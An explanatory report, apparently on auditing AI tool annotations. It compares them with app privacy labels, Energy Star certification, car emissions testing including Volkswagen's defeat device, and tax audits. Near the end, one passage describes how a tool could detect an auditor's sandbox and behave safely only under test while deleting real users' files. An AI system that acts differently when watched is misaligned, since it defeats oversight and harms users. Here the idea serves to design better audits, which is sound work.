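In a 2022 study, Li, Reiman and colleagues interviewed 12 iPhone developers about their apps' privacy labels. According to Khandelwal and colleagues, the developers' errors included both declaring too much and declaring too little. *Matcha* (2024) introduces a tool to help developers fill in Google's form. It reports that errors arose partly because developers often misread terms such as "data collection", and because many did not know that the makers of outside libraries publish guidance on what to declare.

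Khandelwal and colleagues then questioned Android developers on a much larger scale, choosing apps with puzzling labels. Some developers, for instance, claimed to collect and share no data but also to encrypt the data they sent. For each of three such patterns, the researchers emailed the developers of the 10,000 most installed apps. They had 889 replies after removing automatic and non-English ones, and analyzed 225 in detail, stopping once new replies added no new themes.

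Some developers had misunderstood the rules. One wrote that they had declared no data collection because their app collected only anonymous statistics through Firebase, a Google service. An administrator at another company, not a native speaker of English, did not understand the word "ephemerally" and ticked the wrong box, so the store page did not show data that the company had declared. Others had forgotten to update the label after changing the app, a kind of drift that also affects tool annotations.

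Libraries caused much of the confusion. *The Overview of Privacy Labels and their Compatibility with Privacy Policies* (2023) quotes a developer who "had to guess that Google is sending data". Guidance from a library's maker does not always help. Xiao and colleagues found such guidance for 18 of 30 popular libraries, and when they compared it with the libraries' traffic, 14 of the 18 guides were incomplete, incorrect or vague. The guide for Flurry, an analytics library, did not mention location, but the library collected precise location from 76 apps, so a developer who followed the guide would have published a false label.

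Some app owners never see the privacy label form. Small businesses often use a company that builds apps from templates and submits them on the customer's behalf. Xiao and colleagues found nine such companies behind 133 apps with faulty labels. One of them, Appy Pie, had built 15 of these apps, all labeled "Data Not Collected". The owner of a beauty clinic whose app sends out its customers' locations may not know that the label exists.

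Arkalakis and colleagues traced 41% of the discrepancies in collected data to the apps' own code rather than to libraries. Even when data goes to an outside company, the developer may have sent it deliberately. For example, OneSignal, a notification service, lets developers attach information about a user by writing an explicit instruction. Xiao and colleagues found that an app for labor union members used this service to send social security numbers and employee IDs without declaring either on its label. Whoever wrote that code knew what it sent, but someone else may have filled in the label form.

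Google's own apps are a useful test because Google wrote the rules and almost certainly knows them. Arkalakis and colleagues found discrepancies in 47 of the 99 Google apps they could run, and none of the discrepancies came from outside libraries. Google may have neglected its labels, but the figure probably also includes behavior that Google's definitions exempt.

### Do the errors favor the developer?

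If developers shape their labels to attract users, they should understate data collection more often than they overstate it. The high error rates above don't show this, because the traffic studies looked only for understatement. Their method can't detect overstatement, since an app that declares location collection but sends no location data during a five-minute test may still send some later.

Khandelwal and colleagues checked whether labels understated or overstated what apps do with data. Of 15,000 of the most popular apps whose developers declared no sharing with other companies, 42% contained an advertising or analytics library. The study also found that 11.5% of apps declared precise location although they had never requested permission to read it. Some of these labels may be right, since a user can type in an address. More than 3,500 apps listed at least six of Google's seven purposes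 for every kind of data, which suggests that their developers ticked nearly every box.

Developers also corrected their labels in both directions. Between June 2022 and May 2023, about 45,000 apps went from declaring no data collection to declaring some, and 44,000 went from declaring some to declaring none. For data sharing, 37,000 apps started declaring it and 42,000 stopped. Some of these edits reflect real changes in the apps, such as dropping advertisements. But if most developers had begun by understating and then corrected themselves, additions should have far outnumbered removals.

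In the study, 41% of the developers who wrote by email that they did not collect data had labels declaring that they did. It is unclear how many of these labels overstated data collection, because many of the developers probably meant that they did not collect data themselves, while a library in the app did. In those cases the label was right despite the misleading email.

Understatement is probably the more common error, given the 42% and the results of the traffic studies. Developers have an incentive to understate, but honest ignorance would produce the same error. A developer who doesn't know what a library sends will leave it out, which always makes the app look better than it is. The wrong purposes that Xiao and colleagues found are just as ambiguous. Developers most often claimed that they needed data for "App Functionality", and 347 did so for data that went to advertising. They may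 have chosen that purpose because users object to it less, or because it is the natural choice for someone who is unsure.

The cause of overstatement is clearer. Some developers cared more about avoiding rejection than about attracting cautious users. Several told Khandelwal and colleagues that Google looks for data that an app sends and the label omits, but not for data that the label lists and the app doesn't send. One therefore considered it "safe to declare all possible data". Another declared data that the app did not collect, because Google would not otherwise publish the app.

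Checking labels for errors in one direction can lead to errors in the other. For tool annotations, those errors would be less harmful, but they would still make the labels less informative.

### What happens to a false label

Apple displays the labels without verifying them. In 2021 a *Washington Post* columnist checked a couple of dozen apps and found more than a dozen misleading or inaccurate labels, 9to5Mac reported. Apple said it relied on developers to be honest and acted when it learned of a false label. After the columnist's check, the makers of the game Match 3D and the social network Rumble corrected their labels. A third app, which sent tracking data to Facebook and Google, still had the wrong label when the column appeared.

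Koch and colleagues pointed out that Apple could easily do better. A small university team had tested well over a thousand apps, and the advertising identifier is simple to search for. The phone's operating system can also detect when an app requests the identifier without the user's permission. Apple has since made iOS, from version 15.2, able to show users which sensors and data each app has used and which internet addresses it has contacted.

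Google promises more than Apple does. Its policy requires labels to be accurate, up to date and consistent with the app's privacy policy, and Google reviews the form along with the app. But as of August 2026, Google still tells developers in its help pages that "You alone are responsible" for complete and accurate declarations. When Mozilla asked how many apps Google had reviewed or acted against, Google gave no numbers. It answered that it requires developers to correct inaccurate forms and that apps that don't comply face enforcement.

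Google carries out some audits. Khandelwal and colleagues quote a notice in which Google told a developer that it had detected undeclared data leaving users' phones. Google said it would reject updates to the app if the developer did not fix this by August 22, 2022. Google also sells a service called Checks, which lets developers compare an app's behavior with its label before submitting the app. Large companies can easily afford Checks, but the small developers who most need help may not be able to.

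The results of Arkalakis and colleagues suggest that such checks had little effect on the overall error rate. Of the 3,363 apps with discrepancies in March 2023, only 81 (2.4%) had corrected them all by June, and 72 apps that previously had none had acquired some. Even if Google had prompted every correction, a 2.4% chance of detection would deter a developer only if the penalty were about 40 times the gain from the false label. In practice, a developer who complies with a notice only has to correct the form, so the penalty is close to zero.

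This calculation is a little unfair to Google, because many of the discrepancies did not break its rules and gave it no reason to act. By September 2023, 225 of the apps had disappeared from the store. Of those, 213 (95%) had discrepancies in March, compared with 81% of all apps. Google may have removed some of them over their data practices, but developers may also have withdrawn some after neglecting both the apps and their labels.

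*Challenges in Android Data Disclosure* (2026), a study of developers' difficulties with Google's privacy label form, cites a report that Google blocked 2.36 million apps in 2024. That total covers violations of any Play store policy, so it does not measure how often Google acts on false labels.

Regulators could in principle treat a false label as a deceptive statement to consumers, and members of the US Congress raised concerns about misleading labels soon after Apple introduced them. In Europe, regulators can act more directly by using privacy law against the data collection itself. Koch and colleagues found 352 apps that sent personal data without showing a consent dialog or privacy notice in the first minute. A regulator can pursue such an app without having to prove anything about its label.

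The labels' current accuracy is also unclear. The newest data in the accuracy studies above come from January 2024, and the newest tests of running apps from September 2023. Google and Apple may have improved their checks since then, and developers have had time to learn the forms.

### A badge for a different test

Google lets developers add a badge to the Data Safety section showing that their app has had an independent security review. The developer pays an outside organization to test the app against a published security standard. Google warns that this review may not verify the developer's declarations about data, but readers may take the badge as confirmation that the rest of the label is true.

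Arkalakis and colleagues found discrepancies in 16 of the 34 apps with the badge in March 2023, 8 of 26 in June and 9 of 27 in September. These rates of 31% to 47% are well below the 81% for apps in general. The reviews may have led developers to discover undeclared data, since the standard's testing guide covers how to look for it. But it is at least as likely that developers who pay for a security review were more careful to begin with. The sample is too small to distinguish between the two explanations.

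## Energy Star: from self-certification to independent testing

Energy Star is a US government label for products that use less energy than comparable models. Until the end of 2010, most manufacturers decided for themselves whether their products qualified. Since January 2011, an outside organization has had to certify each new product based on laboratory results before it can carry the label.

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) started Energy Star in 1992 for computers and monitors, and the Department of Energy (DOE) joined in 1996. By 2009 the label covered more than 40,000 models from over 2,400 manufacturers. EPA typically sets each product type's standard so that about the top quarter of models meet it.

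### What the label is worth to a manufacturer

The label is voluntary, but many buyers look for it. The EPA Office of Inspector General's *ENERGY STAR Program Integrity Can Be Enhanced Through Expanded Product Testing* (2009) cites a 2008 survey of households that recognized the label and had recently bought a type of product it covers. Of these households, 73% had bought a labeled product.

Government money adds to the demand. Federal agencies must, with few exceptions, buy products that have the label or meet a related federal standard. In 2009 the government also provided almost $300 million for rebates on labeled appliances. By May 2011 consumers had received 1.6 million rebates, worth about $150 each.

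Some manufacturers told the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, that the label was close to compulsory. According to GAO's *Energy Star* (2011), a few said they often needed labeled products to compete for space in important stores, and one sold almost entirely to governments that had to buy labeled products. These manufacturers had more to gain from a false label than most tool authors do.

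### How manufacturers certified their own products

A manufacturer first signed a partnership agreement with EPA or DOE. It then submitted a form listing the product's energy figures and certified that the product met the standard. For a few products, such as compact fluorescent bulbs, it also had to supply results from an accredited independent laboratory. ACHR News reported that EPA had wanted to avoid a bottleneck that would keep efficient products off the market.

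After that, the program relied largely on manufacturers to test their competitors' products and report false claims. This sometimes worked, as when competitors complained about LG's refrigerators. The complaints led to a dispute over test methods, and DOE eventually ordered LG to remove the label from some models. EPA did not test products itself until 2002, and it tested only 244 models between then and 2009.

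### Fifteen certificates for products that did not exist

*Energy Star Program* (2010) describes an undercover test of the application process that GAO began in June 2009. Investigators invented four manufacturers and gave them websites, rented mailboxes and cell phones. All four became Energy Star partners within two weeks. The investigators then applied for labels for 20 invented products, using made-up figures that met the standards. By March 2010 Energy Star had certified 15 of the products, rejected two and not yet responded on the other three.

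| What the program required | Certified | Rejected | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The manufacturer's word (16 products) | 14 | 0 | 2 |
| Independent verification (4 products) | 1 | 2 | 1 |

One certified product was a gasoline-powered alarm clock. The application gave its model name as "Black Gold" and its size as 18 by 15 by 10 inches, about that of a small generator, and described it as "sleek, durable, easy on your electric bill, and surprisingly quiet". An automated online system processed the application, and staff reviewed an entry only if unusual figures triggered a flag. The clock's figures were plausible, so EPA officials thought it likely that nobody had read the description.

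Unusual figures did not always stop an application either. GAO claimed that its dehumidifier was 20% more efficient than the best one on the program's list. Officials emailed to ask whether the figure was correct and certified the dehumidifier after GAO said it was. They also certified an air cleaner whose picture on the manufacturer's website showed a space heater with a feather duster and fly strips attached.

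Officials rejected a ventilating fan and a light bulb, both of which needed independent verification. GAO had claimed that the Home Ventilating Institute, an industry laboratory, had tested the fan, but officials checked with the institute and found that it had not. The air cleaner also needed outside evidence that it met an ozone safety standard. GAO left out the required file number, and officials accepted an emailed assurance instead. The requirement for independent evidence worked only when officials got that evidence from someone other than the applicant.

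Real companies believed the listings. Two of the fictitious manufacturers received purchase requests, including one for large recurring orders of a power adapter.

### How many real labels were false

GAO's result shows that someone who tried to cheat would probably have succeeded, but not how many manufacturers tried, so it does not mean that 75% of Energy Star labels were false. GAO also did not examine the checks on products already on sale. Estimating the share of false labels requires buying labeled products and measuring them, which two government agencies did shortly before the reform.

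EPA's inspector general bought two units each of 60 labeled models of printers, computer monitors, and audio and DVD equipment. A government laboratory found that 118 of the 120 units met the standard. The other two, both the same model of printer, failed a requirement for how quickly they switched to sleep mode.

However, the standards were easy to meet, so manufacturers had little reason to lie. The labeled monitors beat their standard by 16% to 55%, and 18 of the 30 unlabeled units the inspector general tested would also have qualified. Almost all the labels were true, but they did little to help buyers identify the more efficient products.

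Household appliances did worse. In 2010 DOE tested one unit each of 239 randomly selected labeled models (*ENERGY STAR Verification Testing Program*), and 44 models (18%) missed the standard by more than 5% (DOE 2012). DOE then tested up to seven more units of most of these models, because a single bad result could come from a faulty unit. Of the 44 models, 12 met the standard, DOE referred 24 to EPA as failures, and eight remained unresolved. The failure rate was therefore between 10% and 13%, not counting models that missed by less than 5% on the first test.

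Two refrigerators missed the standard by more than 150%, which means they used over two and a half times the energy allowed. The tests could not show whether any manufacturer had lied. In a separate case, the appliance maker Haier found that a defective part might have caused four of its freezer models to use more energy than the company had reported.

### Tests before and after a product goes on sale

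EPA and DOE had already agreed in September 2009, before GAO finished its investigation, to require tests in accredited laboratories. The new system took effect on January 1, 2011:

1. EPA recognizes accreditation bodies, which check that laboratories and certification bodies are competent and impartial.
2. A recognized laboratory tests the product.
3. A certification body reviews the results. If the product meets the standard, the certification body certifies it and sends the data to EPA, and the manufacturer can use the label.
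4. Each year, the certification bodies choose some of the models they have certified, obtain them from stores or warehouses where possible, and have them tested again.
5. If a model fails, the certification body tells EPA within two days, and the manufacturer has 20 days to respond. EPA then decides whether to disqualify the model, which means that it loses the label and goes on a public list.

The manufacturer pays for the later tests but cannot choose which unit the laboratory gets, so it cannot supply one that it has specially prepared. Manufacturers also pay the certification bodies, a conflict of interest common to many auditing systems. For many types of product, the certification bodies have to test at least 10% of models a year, according to EPA's *ENERGY STAR Verification Testing by Product Category* (2026). At least half of the models tested must be chosen at random. EPA can nominate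 the rest, for example because a model sells well, an earlier one failed or a competitor has complained.

A 10% chance of detection deters a manufacturer only if getting caught costs at least nine times as much as the false label earns, according to the formula in the first section. EPA has no statutory power to enforce the program's rules, so it relies on trademark law and its agreements with manufacturers. But losing the label can be expensive if a company's retailers or government customers require it. The later tests also aren't the only deterrent, because a dishonest manufacturer must first get a product through the laboratory.

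### Costs, objections and a change of management

GAO interviewed 23 manufacturers in 2010 and 2011, too few to represent the whole industry. Almost all said that taking part had become more expensive, and many considered the independent tests unnecessary. Small companies worried most, because they had fewer sales to spread the cost over. One said that certification cost too much for specialty products. Some manufacturers expected to certify fewer products, but almost all planned to stay in the program.

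The inspector general's study cost $489,338 for 75 models, labeled and unlabeled, or about $6,500 each. That includes staff time for the whole evaluation, so a routine test should be cheaper. At $6,500 each, testing all 40,000 labeled models would have cost about $260 million, more than four times the program's 2011 budget. This helps explain why EPA made manufacturers pay for testing and had only a sample of models retested.

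Manufacturers also objected that they had no independent way to appeal. They could dispute a failed test with EPA, but EPA's decision was final, and a mistake could cost them sales. GAO recommended that EPA consider an independent review process, and EPA neither agreed nor disagreed. Despite these complaints, 18 of the 23 manufacturers were satisfied with their decision to join. Many retailers, states and utilities told GAO that independent testing made the program more credible.

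Leadership of Energy Star is moving from EPA to DOE. *EPA hands Energy Star to DOE* (Marshall, 2026) reported that the Trump administration had considered eliminating the program. Congress instead provided $33 million for EPA to run it in the 2026 fiscal year, according to the Alliance to Save Energy's *ENERGY STAR at the Crossroads*. The program's 2011 EPA budget was $53 million, not adjusted for inflation. The two agencies agreed to the transfer on March 3, 2026, and released a detailed plan on August 28. ASA's *ENERGY STAR Transition Plan Sets Twelve-Month Path from EPA to DOE* (2026) gives July 2027 as the expected completion date.

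Independent testing is still required, but staff cuts have slowed the certification of new products, according to Contracting Business' *Department of Energy Takes Control of Energy Star Efficiency Program* (2026). It is too early to tell whether the cuts have affected accuracy, since the latest test results EPA lists are from 2023.

### Did independent testing make the labels more accurate?

Measured compliance was lower after the reform, but the figures cover different ranges of products, so the drop may not mean that the labels became less accurate. In the inspector general's study, which tested only three types of electronics, 98% of labeled units met the standard. For the later figures, which cover products ranging from boilers to light bulbs, the compliance rate was 93% in 2012, according to Contracting Business' *AHRI's EPA Energy Star Compliance Rate Reaches 97%* (2013), and 94% in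 2023, according to EPA's *ENERGY STAR Labeled Products* (2024).

Lighting accounts for most of the failures. In 2023 the certification bodies tested 1,218 models and EPA disqualified 74. Bulbs, light fixtures and decorative light strings made up 45 of the disqualified models but only 132 of the tested ones. For all other products, the certification bodies tested 1,086 models and EPA disqualified 29, a failure rate of about 2.7%. This rate is approximate because some of the models disqualified in 2023 had failed a test in an earlier year.

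It is fairer to compare the same types of appliance before and after the reform:

| Appliance | Failures in DOE's 2010 tests | Disqualifications in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Refrigerators and freezers | 8 of 94 | 5 of 120 |
| Clothes washers | 2 of 39 | 1 of 19 |
| Dishwashers | 1 of 10 | 0 of 13 |
| Water heaters | 0 of 19 | 0 of 17 |
| Room air conditioners | 13 of 77 | 0 of 20 |
| All of these | 24 of 239 (10%) | 6 of 189 (3%) |

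A fall from 10% to 3% is probably too large to be chance, but room air conditioners account for much of it. Without them, the rate fell from 6.8% to 3.6%, which could easily be chance with so few failures. The two columns also measure slightly different things. The 2010 column counts models referred to EPA, which may have cleared some of them, and that would make the improvement look too large. But DOE chose its models at random, whereas EPA could nominate up to half of those tested in 2023. If EPA nominated models that were more likely to fail, the real improvement was larger than these figures show.

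Other things besides independent testing also changed in those 13 years. In January 2010 DOE reached its first settlement to enforce the federal minimum standards for appliances, which apply with or without the Energy Star label. EPA revised many of the label's own standards. Some manufacturers may have left the program rather than pay for tests, but EPA did not track how many. If the careless ones left, the remaining labels would have become more accurate even if no product had improved. Buyers would still benefit, because they could rely on the label more.

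The comparison is therefore only moderate evidence that independent testing improved accuracy, and it gives no reliable estimate of how much of the improvement came from the tests. The case for checking applications is stronger, because GAO's investigation showed how easily a manufacturer could get a label for a nonexistent product without such checks.

Checking a product only once has limits, because a laboratory tests a few samples and the factory's later output may be worse. Compact fluorescent bulbs needed independent test results even before the reform, yet EPA later found that they failed disproportionately often. In 2013 EPA tightened its rules for brands that sold compact fluorescent bulbs from factories with many failures, requiring them to have more of the same factory's bulbs tested and to document better quality control. The disqualification rate then "decreased meaningfully",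 according to EPA's *ENERGY STAR Products Integrity Archive Page*. Some of that decrease might have happened anyway, since an unusually bad period is often followed by a more normal one.

### A refrigerator stays the same, but software can change daily

DOE's rules treat all refrigerators with essentially identical energy characteristics as one "basic model", so one set of laboratory energy tests can usually cover every unit of that model a factory makes for years. Retests are needed mainly to catch manufacturing problems.

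A developer can change an MCP server's code every day. A certificate would apply only to the version that the auditor tested, and if the server runs on its owner's machine, the host cannot tell whether that version is still in use. Tools are also harder to test than refrigerators. A refrigerator's energy use has to stay below a set limit under a standard procedure, but the effect of a tool such as `execute_sql` depends on its input.

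Software has made even appliances harder to test. GAO noted warnings from *Consumer Reports* and DOE's inspector general that manufacturers could use computer controls to manipulate energy test results, as some car makers did with emissions tests.

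## Car fuel and emissions ratings: products that behave differently under test

Every new car sold in the European Union must have a label showing its official fuel consumption. Tool annotations are optional, but a car maker cannot leave this figure off a model that burns a lot of fuel. The figure comes from a standard laboratory test, and Energy Star labels have also relied on testing since 2011. Yet by the mid-2010s new cars used roughly 40% more fuel on the road than in the test, and Volkswagen had sold diesel cars whose pollution controls worked fully only during tests.

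### The official test and its loopholes

Until 2017, the European test was the New European Driving Cycle (NEDC). A professional driver took the car through a fixed series of speeds and accelerations on a chassis dynamometer, a kind of treadmill for cars, while equipment captured the exhaust. The laboratory calculated fuel use from the exhaust gases. Nearly all the carbon in fuel leaves the car as carbon dioxide (CO2), so fuel use and CO2 emissions can each be calculated from the other. The treadmill also had to imitate the resistance a car meets on a road, and the carmaker supplied the resistance values.

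Outside facilities ran the tests, but car makers paid them, and the rules were loose. *Who Benefits When Firms Game Corrective Policies?* (Reynaert and Sallee, 2019) reports that nothing expressly prohibited makers from submitting modified cars. Makers removed optional equipment, side mirrors and roof racks, taped over the seams in the bodywork and over-inflated the tires. They could also tune an engine to run especially well at the test speeds, which everyone knew in advance.

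### From 8% to 39%

The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organization, has compared official fuel consumption figures with fuel use on the road for cars built since 2001. It expresses the gap as a percentage of the official figure, so a car rated at 5 liters per 100 km with a gap of 39% actually uses about 7 liters.

*From Laboratory to Road* (Tietge, Díaz and colleagues, 2019) combined 15 sources covering about 1.3 million cars in eight countries, including company fuel cards, car magazines and websites where drivers record their fuel use. The gap between official and on-road fuel use grew from about 8% for cars from 2001 to 39% for those from 2017. Official CO2 emissions fell by 30% over that period, but emissions on the road fell by only about 10%. The average buyer of a new car paid about €400 a year more for fuel than the official figure implied.

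The ICCT's newest report, Díaz, Tietge and Dornoff (2026), in *On the way to ‘real-world’ CO2 values?*, relies on one German website for the early years, which gives somewhat lower figures. It also covers the Worldwide harmonized Light vehicles Test Procedure (WLTP), which began to replace the old test in 2017, and data from fuel meters inside the cars. These are its results for cars other than plug-in hybrids:

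| Year of car | Official test | Gap reported by German drivers | Gap measured by on-board meters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | NEDC | 4% | – |
| 2016 | NEDC | 37% | – |
| 2018 | NEDC | 30% | – |
| 2018 | WLTP | 8% | – |
| 2021 | WLTP | about 11% | 18% |
| 2023 | WLTP | 12% | 19% |

A gap can exist without cheating, because no laboratory test can match everybody's driving. But this mismatch would explain a steady gap better than one that more than quadrupled. Tietge and colleagues cite one estimate that laboratory tolerances and loopholes accounted for more than half of the gap, and another that the makers' road-resistance values accounted for more than a third. Independent testers had measured higher resistance than the makers declared. Air conditioning, which was off during the test, and other technical changes explained smaller parts.

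### Who gained from the flattering figures

Reynaert and Sallee tracked the gap over time using records of 24 million fuel purchases by 266,000 Dutch drivers, mostly of company cars. For models released before 2007, the gap was fairly stable, between 12% and 20%. In 2007 the EU announced a limit on the average official CO2 emissions of each maker's cars, with heavy fines for exceeding it, and several countries began to tax cars on their official emissions. By 2014 the gap had reached almost 55%. About 65% of the apparent improvement in fuel economy since the new policies was not real.

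The increase remained when the researchers controlled for the model, the season, the distance driven and the age of the car, and it occurred at every large maker. Since the limit applied to a maker's whole range, each maker had a reason to improve the figures of all its models, and a trick that worked on one test car would often work on others. Reynaert and Sallee call their evidence of gaming suggestive but could think of no other plausible explanation. Their data overlap with the ICCT's, so the two studies are not fully independent.

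The old test supplied figures for buyers for about a decade before 2007, but much less depended on those figures then than later. More could likewise come to depend on tool annotations if more hosts use them to decide when to prompt the user.

Car buyers may have gained from the gaming even though it misled them. Reynaert and Sallee simulated a rule requiring a 5% cut in average official fuel consumption. Makers who complied honestly would have to change their prices to steer buyers toward efficient cars they liked less. Gaming let makers avoid this, which was worth about €232 per household to buyers. Choosing cars from false figures cost buyers about €17, leaving a net gain of €215. Without the rule, makers would only have used the false figures to charge more, and buyers would have lost €24.

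The public lost in both cases. Under the 5% rule, gaming raised average fuel consumption by 6.3% compared with honest compliance, and sales rose too. Tietge and colleagues cite an estimate that 11 European countries lost about €10 billion in car taxes in 2016 because of the gap. The gain to buyers depends on assuming that honest compliance would have made them worse off. In another version of the simulation, buyers undervalued fuel savings and would have benefited from more efficient cars, so gaming cost them €375 per household.

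### Volkswagen's defeat device

Volkswagen installed software in its diesel cars that detected an emissions test and turned the pollution controls fully on only during the test. According to EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, which are harmful to breathe, in normal driving. Such software is a "defeat device" under US law, which prohibits it.

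A laboratory test is easy to recognize because the wheels turn at a known series of speeds but nobody needs to steer. According to the EPA's notice to Volkswagen, the software used signals including steering wheel position, speed, how long the engine had been running and air pressure to detect a test.

Some Volkswagen diesels had software written to pass the official emissions test, so the test could not expose it. In 2014, researchers at West Virginia University, working with the ICCT, measured emissions from Volkswagen diesels in use and found too much nitrogen oxide. DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations* recounts how these results led the EPA and California's regulator to the software. The regulators accused the company in September 2015. The affected cars dated back to the 2009 model year, according to the California Air Resources Board's *EPA,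 California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*.

In 2017 Volkswagen pleaded guilty to three felonies, including obstruction of justice. It paid a $2.8 billion criminal penalty and $1.5 billion in civil settlements involving about 590,000 US cars, according to the Justice Department's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty*. These payments were in addition to $17.5 billion from other US agreements, The Local reported.

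Together these sums come to roughly $37,000 per car. If cheating had earned Volkswagen an illustrative $1,000 per car, then by the formula in the first section, a 3% chance of detection would have been enough to make it unprofitable. The company either thought the chance was even lower, did not foresee the penalty, or never weighed the two. Even a huge penalty does little to deter cheating if the product can recognize the only routine check.

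### Tuning to a test and detecting it

Taping a car's seams, tuning its engine to the test and installing a defeat device all produce flattering fuel or emissions ratings, but an auditor needs a different check for each. A taped car differs from the ones in the showroom, so the auditor can buy an ordinary car and test that. A tuned engine behaves the same way whenever the car is driven at the test's speeds, so its advantage should shrink when the auditor varies them. A defeat device changes the car's behavior when it detects a test, so even an ordinary car can pass, and the auditor has to measure cars under conditions the device doesn't recognize as a test.

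Varying a test can raise suspicion about a product without showing why its results changed. Transport & Environment's *No improvement in average efficiency of new cars for four years* reports that an Audi A3 and a Citroën C4 Cactus both emitted far more nitrogen oxides when the European Commission's research center slightly changed the official test conditions. The cars could have been tuned to the official conditions, or they could have detected the test. Fleet Maintenance's *EPA sends Notice of Violation of the Clean Air Act to Volkswagen* reports that after the Volkswagen case, the EPA told all car makers it would add tests designed to find defeat devices.

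### A new test and a meter in every car

The EU required the new laboratory test for all new cars from September 2018. It also introduced road tests for nitrogen oxides, which became mandatory for most new cars by September 2019. Since 2021, new cars with combustion engines have had to carry a meter that records the fuel they burn and the distance they cover over their lifetime.

The new laboratory test made the figures much more realistic. Among cars from 2018, the German drivers' data show a gap of 30% under the old test and 8% under the new one. But the gap has since widened again, and it is larger in the meter data than in the drivers' reports, probably in part because the meters cover more company cars.

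If the owner agrees, garages read the meters when they service a car, and since 2023 inspectors have also read them at periodic inspections. Some cars send the data to their maker wirelessly, and the EU's Euro 7 emissions standard requires new models to do so from November 29, 2026. The makers and national authorities pass the readings to the Commission. The latest dataset covers 9,033,892 cars registered between 2021 and 2024, according to the European Environment Agency.

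The first readings were a poor guide to how much fuel petrol cars use on the road. In March 2024 the Commission reported that petrol cars used 23.7% more fuel than their official figures and diesel cars 18.1% more (covered in CarAdvice's *Real-world emissions 20 per cent higher than test results claim*). But the petrol sample contained only 5% of the petrol cars registered in 2021 (report text on EU Monitor). Díaz and colleagues later had readings from 39% of those cars and found a gap of about 18%.

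The same caution applies to the 19% for 2023, which is based on 13% of that year's cars. Cars that transmit their own data tend to be expensive models, so the early readings may not be typical. Díaz and colleagues weighted the sample to match sales. With the method used by the Commission's research center, the gap is between 22% and 23%. The German drivers' data also show a small rise from 2021 to 2023. TNO (2025), a Dutch research organization, found in fuel-card data that the gap had been growing again since 2022.

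The meters can also show which makers' figures are least realistic. On average, Toyota's cars exceeded their official figures by 9% and Renault's and Fiat's by 26%, although all took the same test.

A weakness of the system as an audit is that carmakers install the meters and collect much of the data. To get a model approved, they must show that the meters are accurate, and they must do so again in later production checks. Fuel-card data and drivers' own records provide a comparison that the carmakers do not control.

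### Plug-in hybrids: an honest test with a wrong assumption

Plug-in hybrids can run on a battery charged from the grid or on a combustion engine. On the road, those registered in 2023 had emissions 401% above the official figure, up from 265% in 2021. The newest EU data, for 2024, show 145 grams of CO2 per km on the road against 24 in the test, according to Transport & Environment's *Plug-in hybrids emit six times, on average, what official tests claim*. Conventional cars emitted 169 grams on the road, so the plug-in hybrids emitted only 14% less.

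Most of this gap comes from the "utility factor", the share of driving that the official calculation assumes is done in electric mode. The Irish Examiner's *Plug-in hybrids pollute almost as much as petrol cars, report finds* gives the assumed share as 84% and the actual share as 27%. Suppose a car emits 150 grams per km when its battery is empty and nothing in electric mode. It would average 0.16 × 150 = 24 grams per km at the assumed share and 0.73 × 150, or about 110 grams, at the actual one. Real cars emit more than this, partly because the engine can also run in electric mode.

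A car's test results can differ from its results on the road even if the car doesn't detect the test and its maker follows every rule, because the test may be based on a wrong assumption about how people drive. A tool label can be wrong for the same reason if an auditor tests `execute_sql` mainly with lookups but agents use it to change data.

The meters exposed the problem but have not yet solved it. The EU adjusted the utility factor in 2025 and plans a further correction in 2027, which the car makers' association wants to cancel, according to Transport & Environment, a group that campaigns for cleaner transport. The readings do not yet affect the CO2 limits makers must meet. The Commission has until the end of 2026 to assess a way of adjusting makers' results for the gap from 2030. Until then, a maker whose cars do badly on the road faces little more than some damage to its reputation.

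### What a tool can learn about its tester

Software can detect a test more easily than a car can. A tool's author could add a few lines of code to check for a new account, a nearly empty database or a request from an auditor's network address. The tool could then leave every file alone during a sandbox test and delete files for real customers. If the server runs on its owner's machine, the auditor cannot inspect the code for such a check.

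A clean test result therefore needs checking against what the tool does in use. For tools that run on the user's computer, the host could record whether files changed after a call to a tool labeled read-only. For tools on a remote server, the host can record only the call and the reply, so the evidence would have to come from elsewhere, such as the change log of the service that holds the data.

Even good records of how tools behave in use would protect tool users less than fuel meters protect drivers. A car that burns too much fuel costs its owner a little extra on every trip, and regulators can collect millions of readings before they act. A tool may do all its damage in one call, so a record of that call can protect only people who have not used the tool yet.

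## Auditing self-reports: tax returns, factory pollution and web privacy seals

An auditor whose income comes from the company it audits has a reason to be lenient. Car makers paid the facilities that tested their cars under the old European fuel test, and manufacturers still pay the organizations that certify products for Energy Star. Two large field experiments, one with Danish taxpayers and one with Indian factories, show what makes checks on self-declarations work, while the privacy seals that TRUSTe sold to websites show how such checks can fail.

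### Danish taxpayers and their employers

A tax return is a self-declaration by someone who gains from understating their income. For some income, such as what private households pay a plumber, the tax authority has little more than the taxpayer's word. For wages and interest, it also receives reports from the employers and banks that pay them. Economists call this third-party reporting.

Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues (2011), in *Unwilling or unable to cheat*, studied a representative sample of over 40,000 Danish taxpayers. The tax authority thoroughly audited a randomly chosen half and did not audit the other half. The next year it sent letters threatening an audit to randomly chosen people in both groups.

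Tax authorities usually audit returns that look suspicious, so their ordinary results exaggerate how common evasion is. Random audits measure evasion among taxpayers in general. The letters were also sent at random, so comparing recipients with other taxpayers shows whether the fear of an audit changes what people declare.

The audits found almost no evasion on income that a third party also reported, but substantial evasion on income that only the taxpayer reported. Overall evasion was modest because third parties report most income in Denmark. Past audits and threatening letters significantly affected self-reported income but had no effect on income reported by third parties.

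Honesty is a poor explanation for Denmark's low evasion, because honest people would declare both kinds of income truthfully, and the auditors found a large difference between the two. Character may still explain part of that difference, since people who want to cheat may choose to be self-employed. The response to the letters is evidence that character isn't the whole explanation. The people who got them were no more honest on average than those who didn't, yet they changed their declarations when an audit seemed more likely.

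The deterrence condition from the first section explains why a second source is so effective. When the penalty equals the tax saved, deterrence requires a 50% chance of detection. If the authority audits 2% of returns, the plumber has at most a 2% chance of being caught and gains from leaving out a job. The employee may be no more honest than the plumber, but leaving out wages carries a close to 100% chance of detection because a computer can compare every return with the employer's report. This also explains why the letters had no effect on income reported by third parties, since an audit could hardly make detection more likely.

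A second source is useful only if it is independent. Employers normally deduct wages from their taxable profits, so an employer who underreported wages would pay more tax. This check fails if the employer and worker agree on cash wages that neither reports. Audits can also miss cash payments that leave no record, so the true evasion rate on self-reported income was probably higher than the measured rate.

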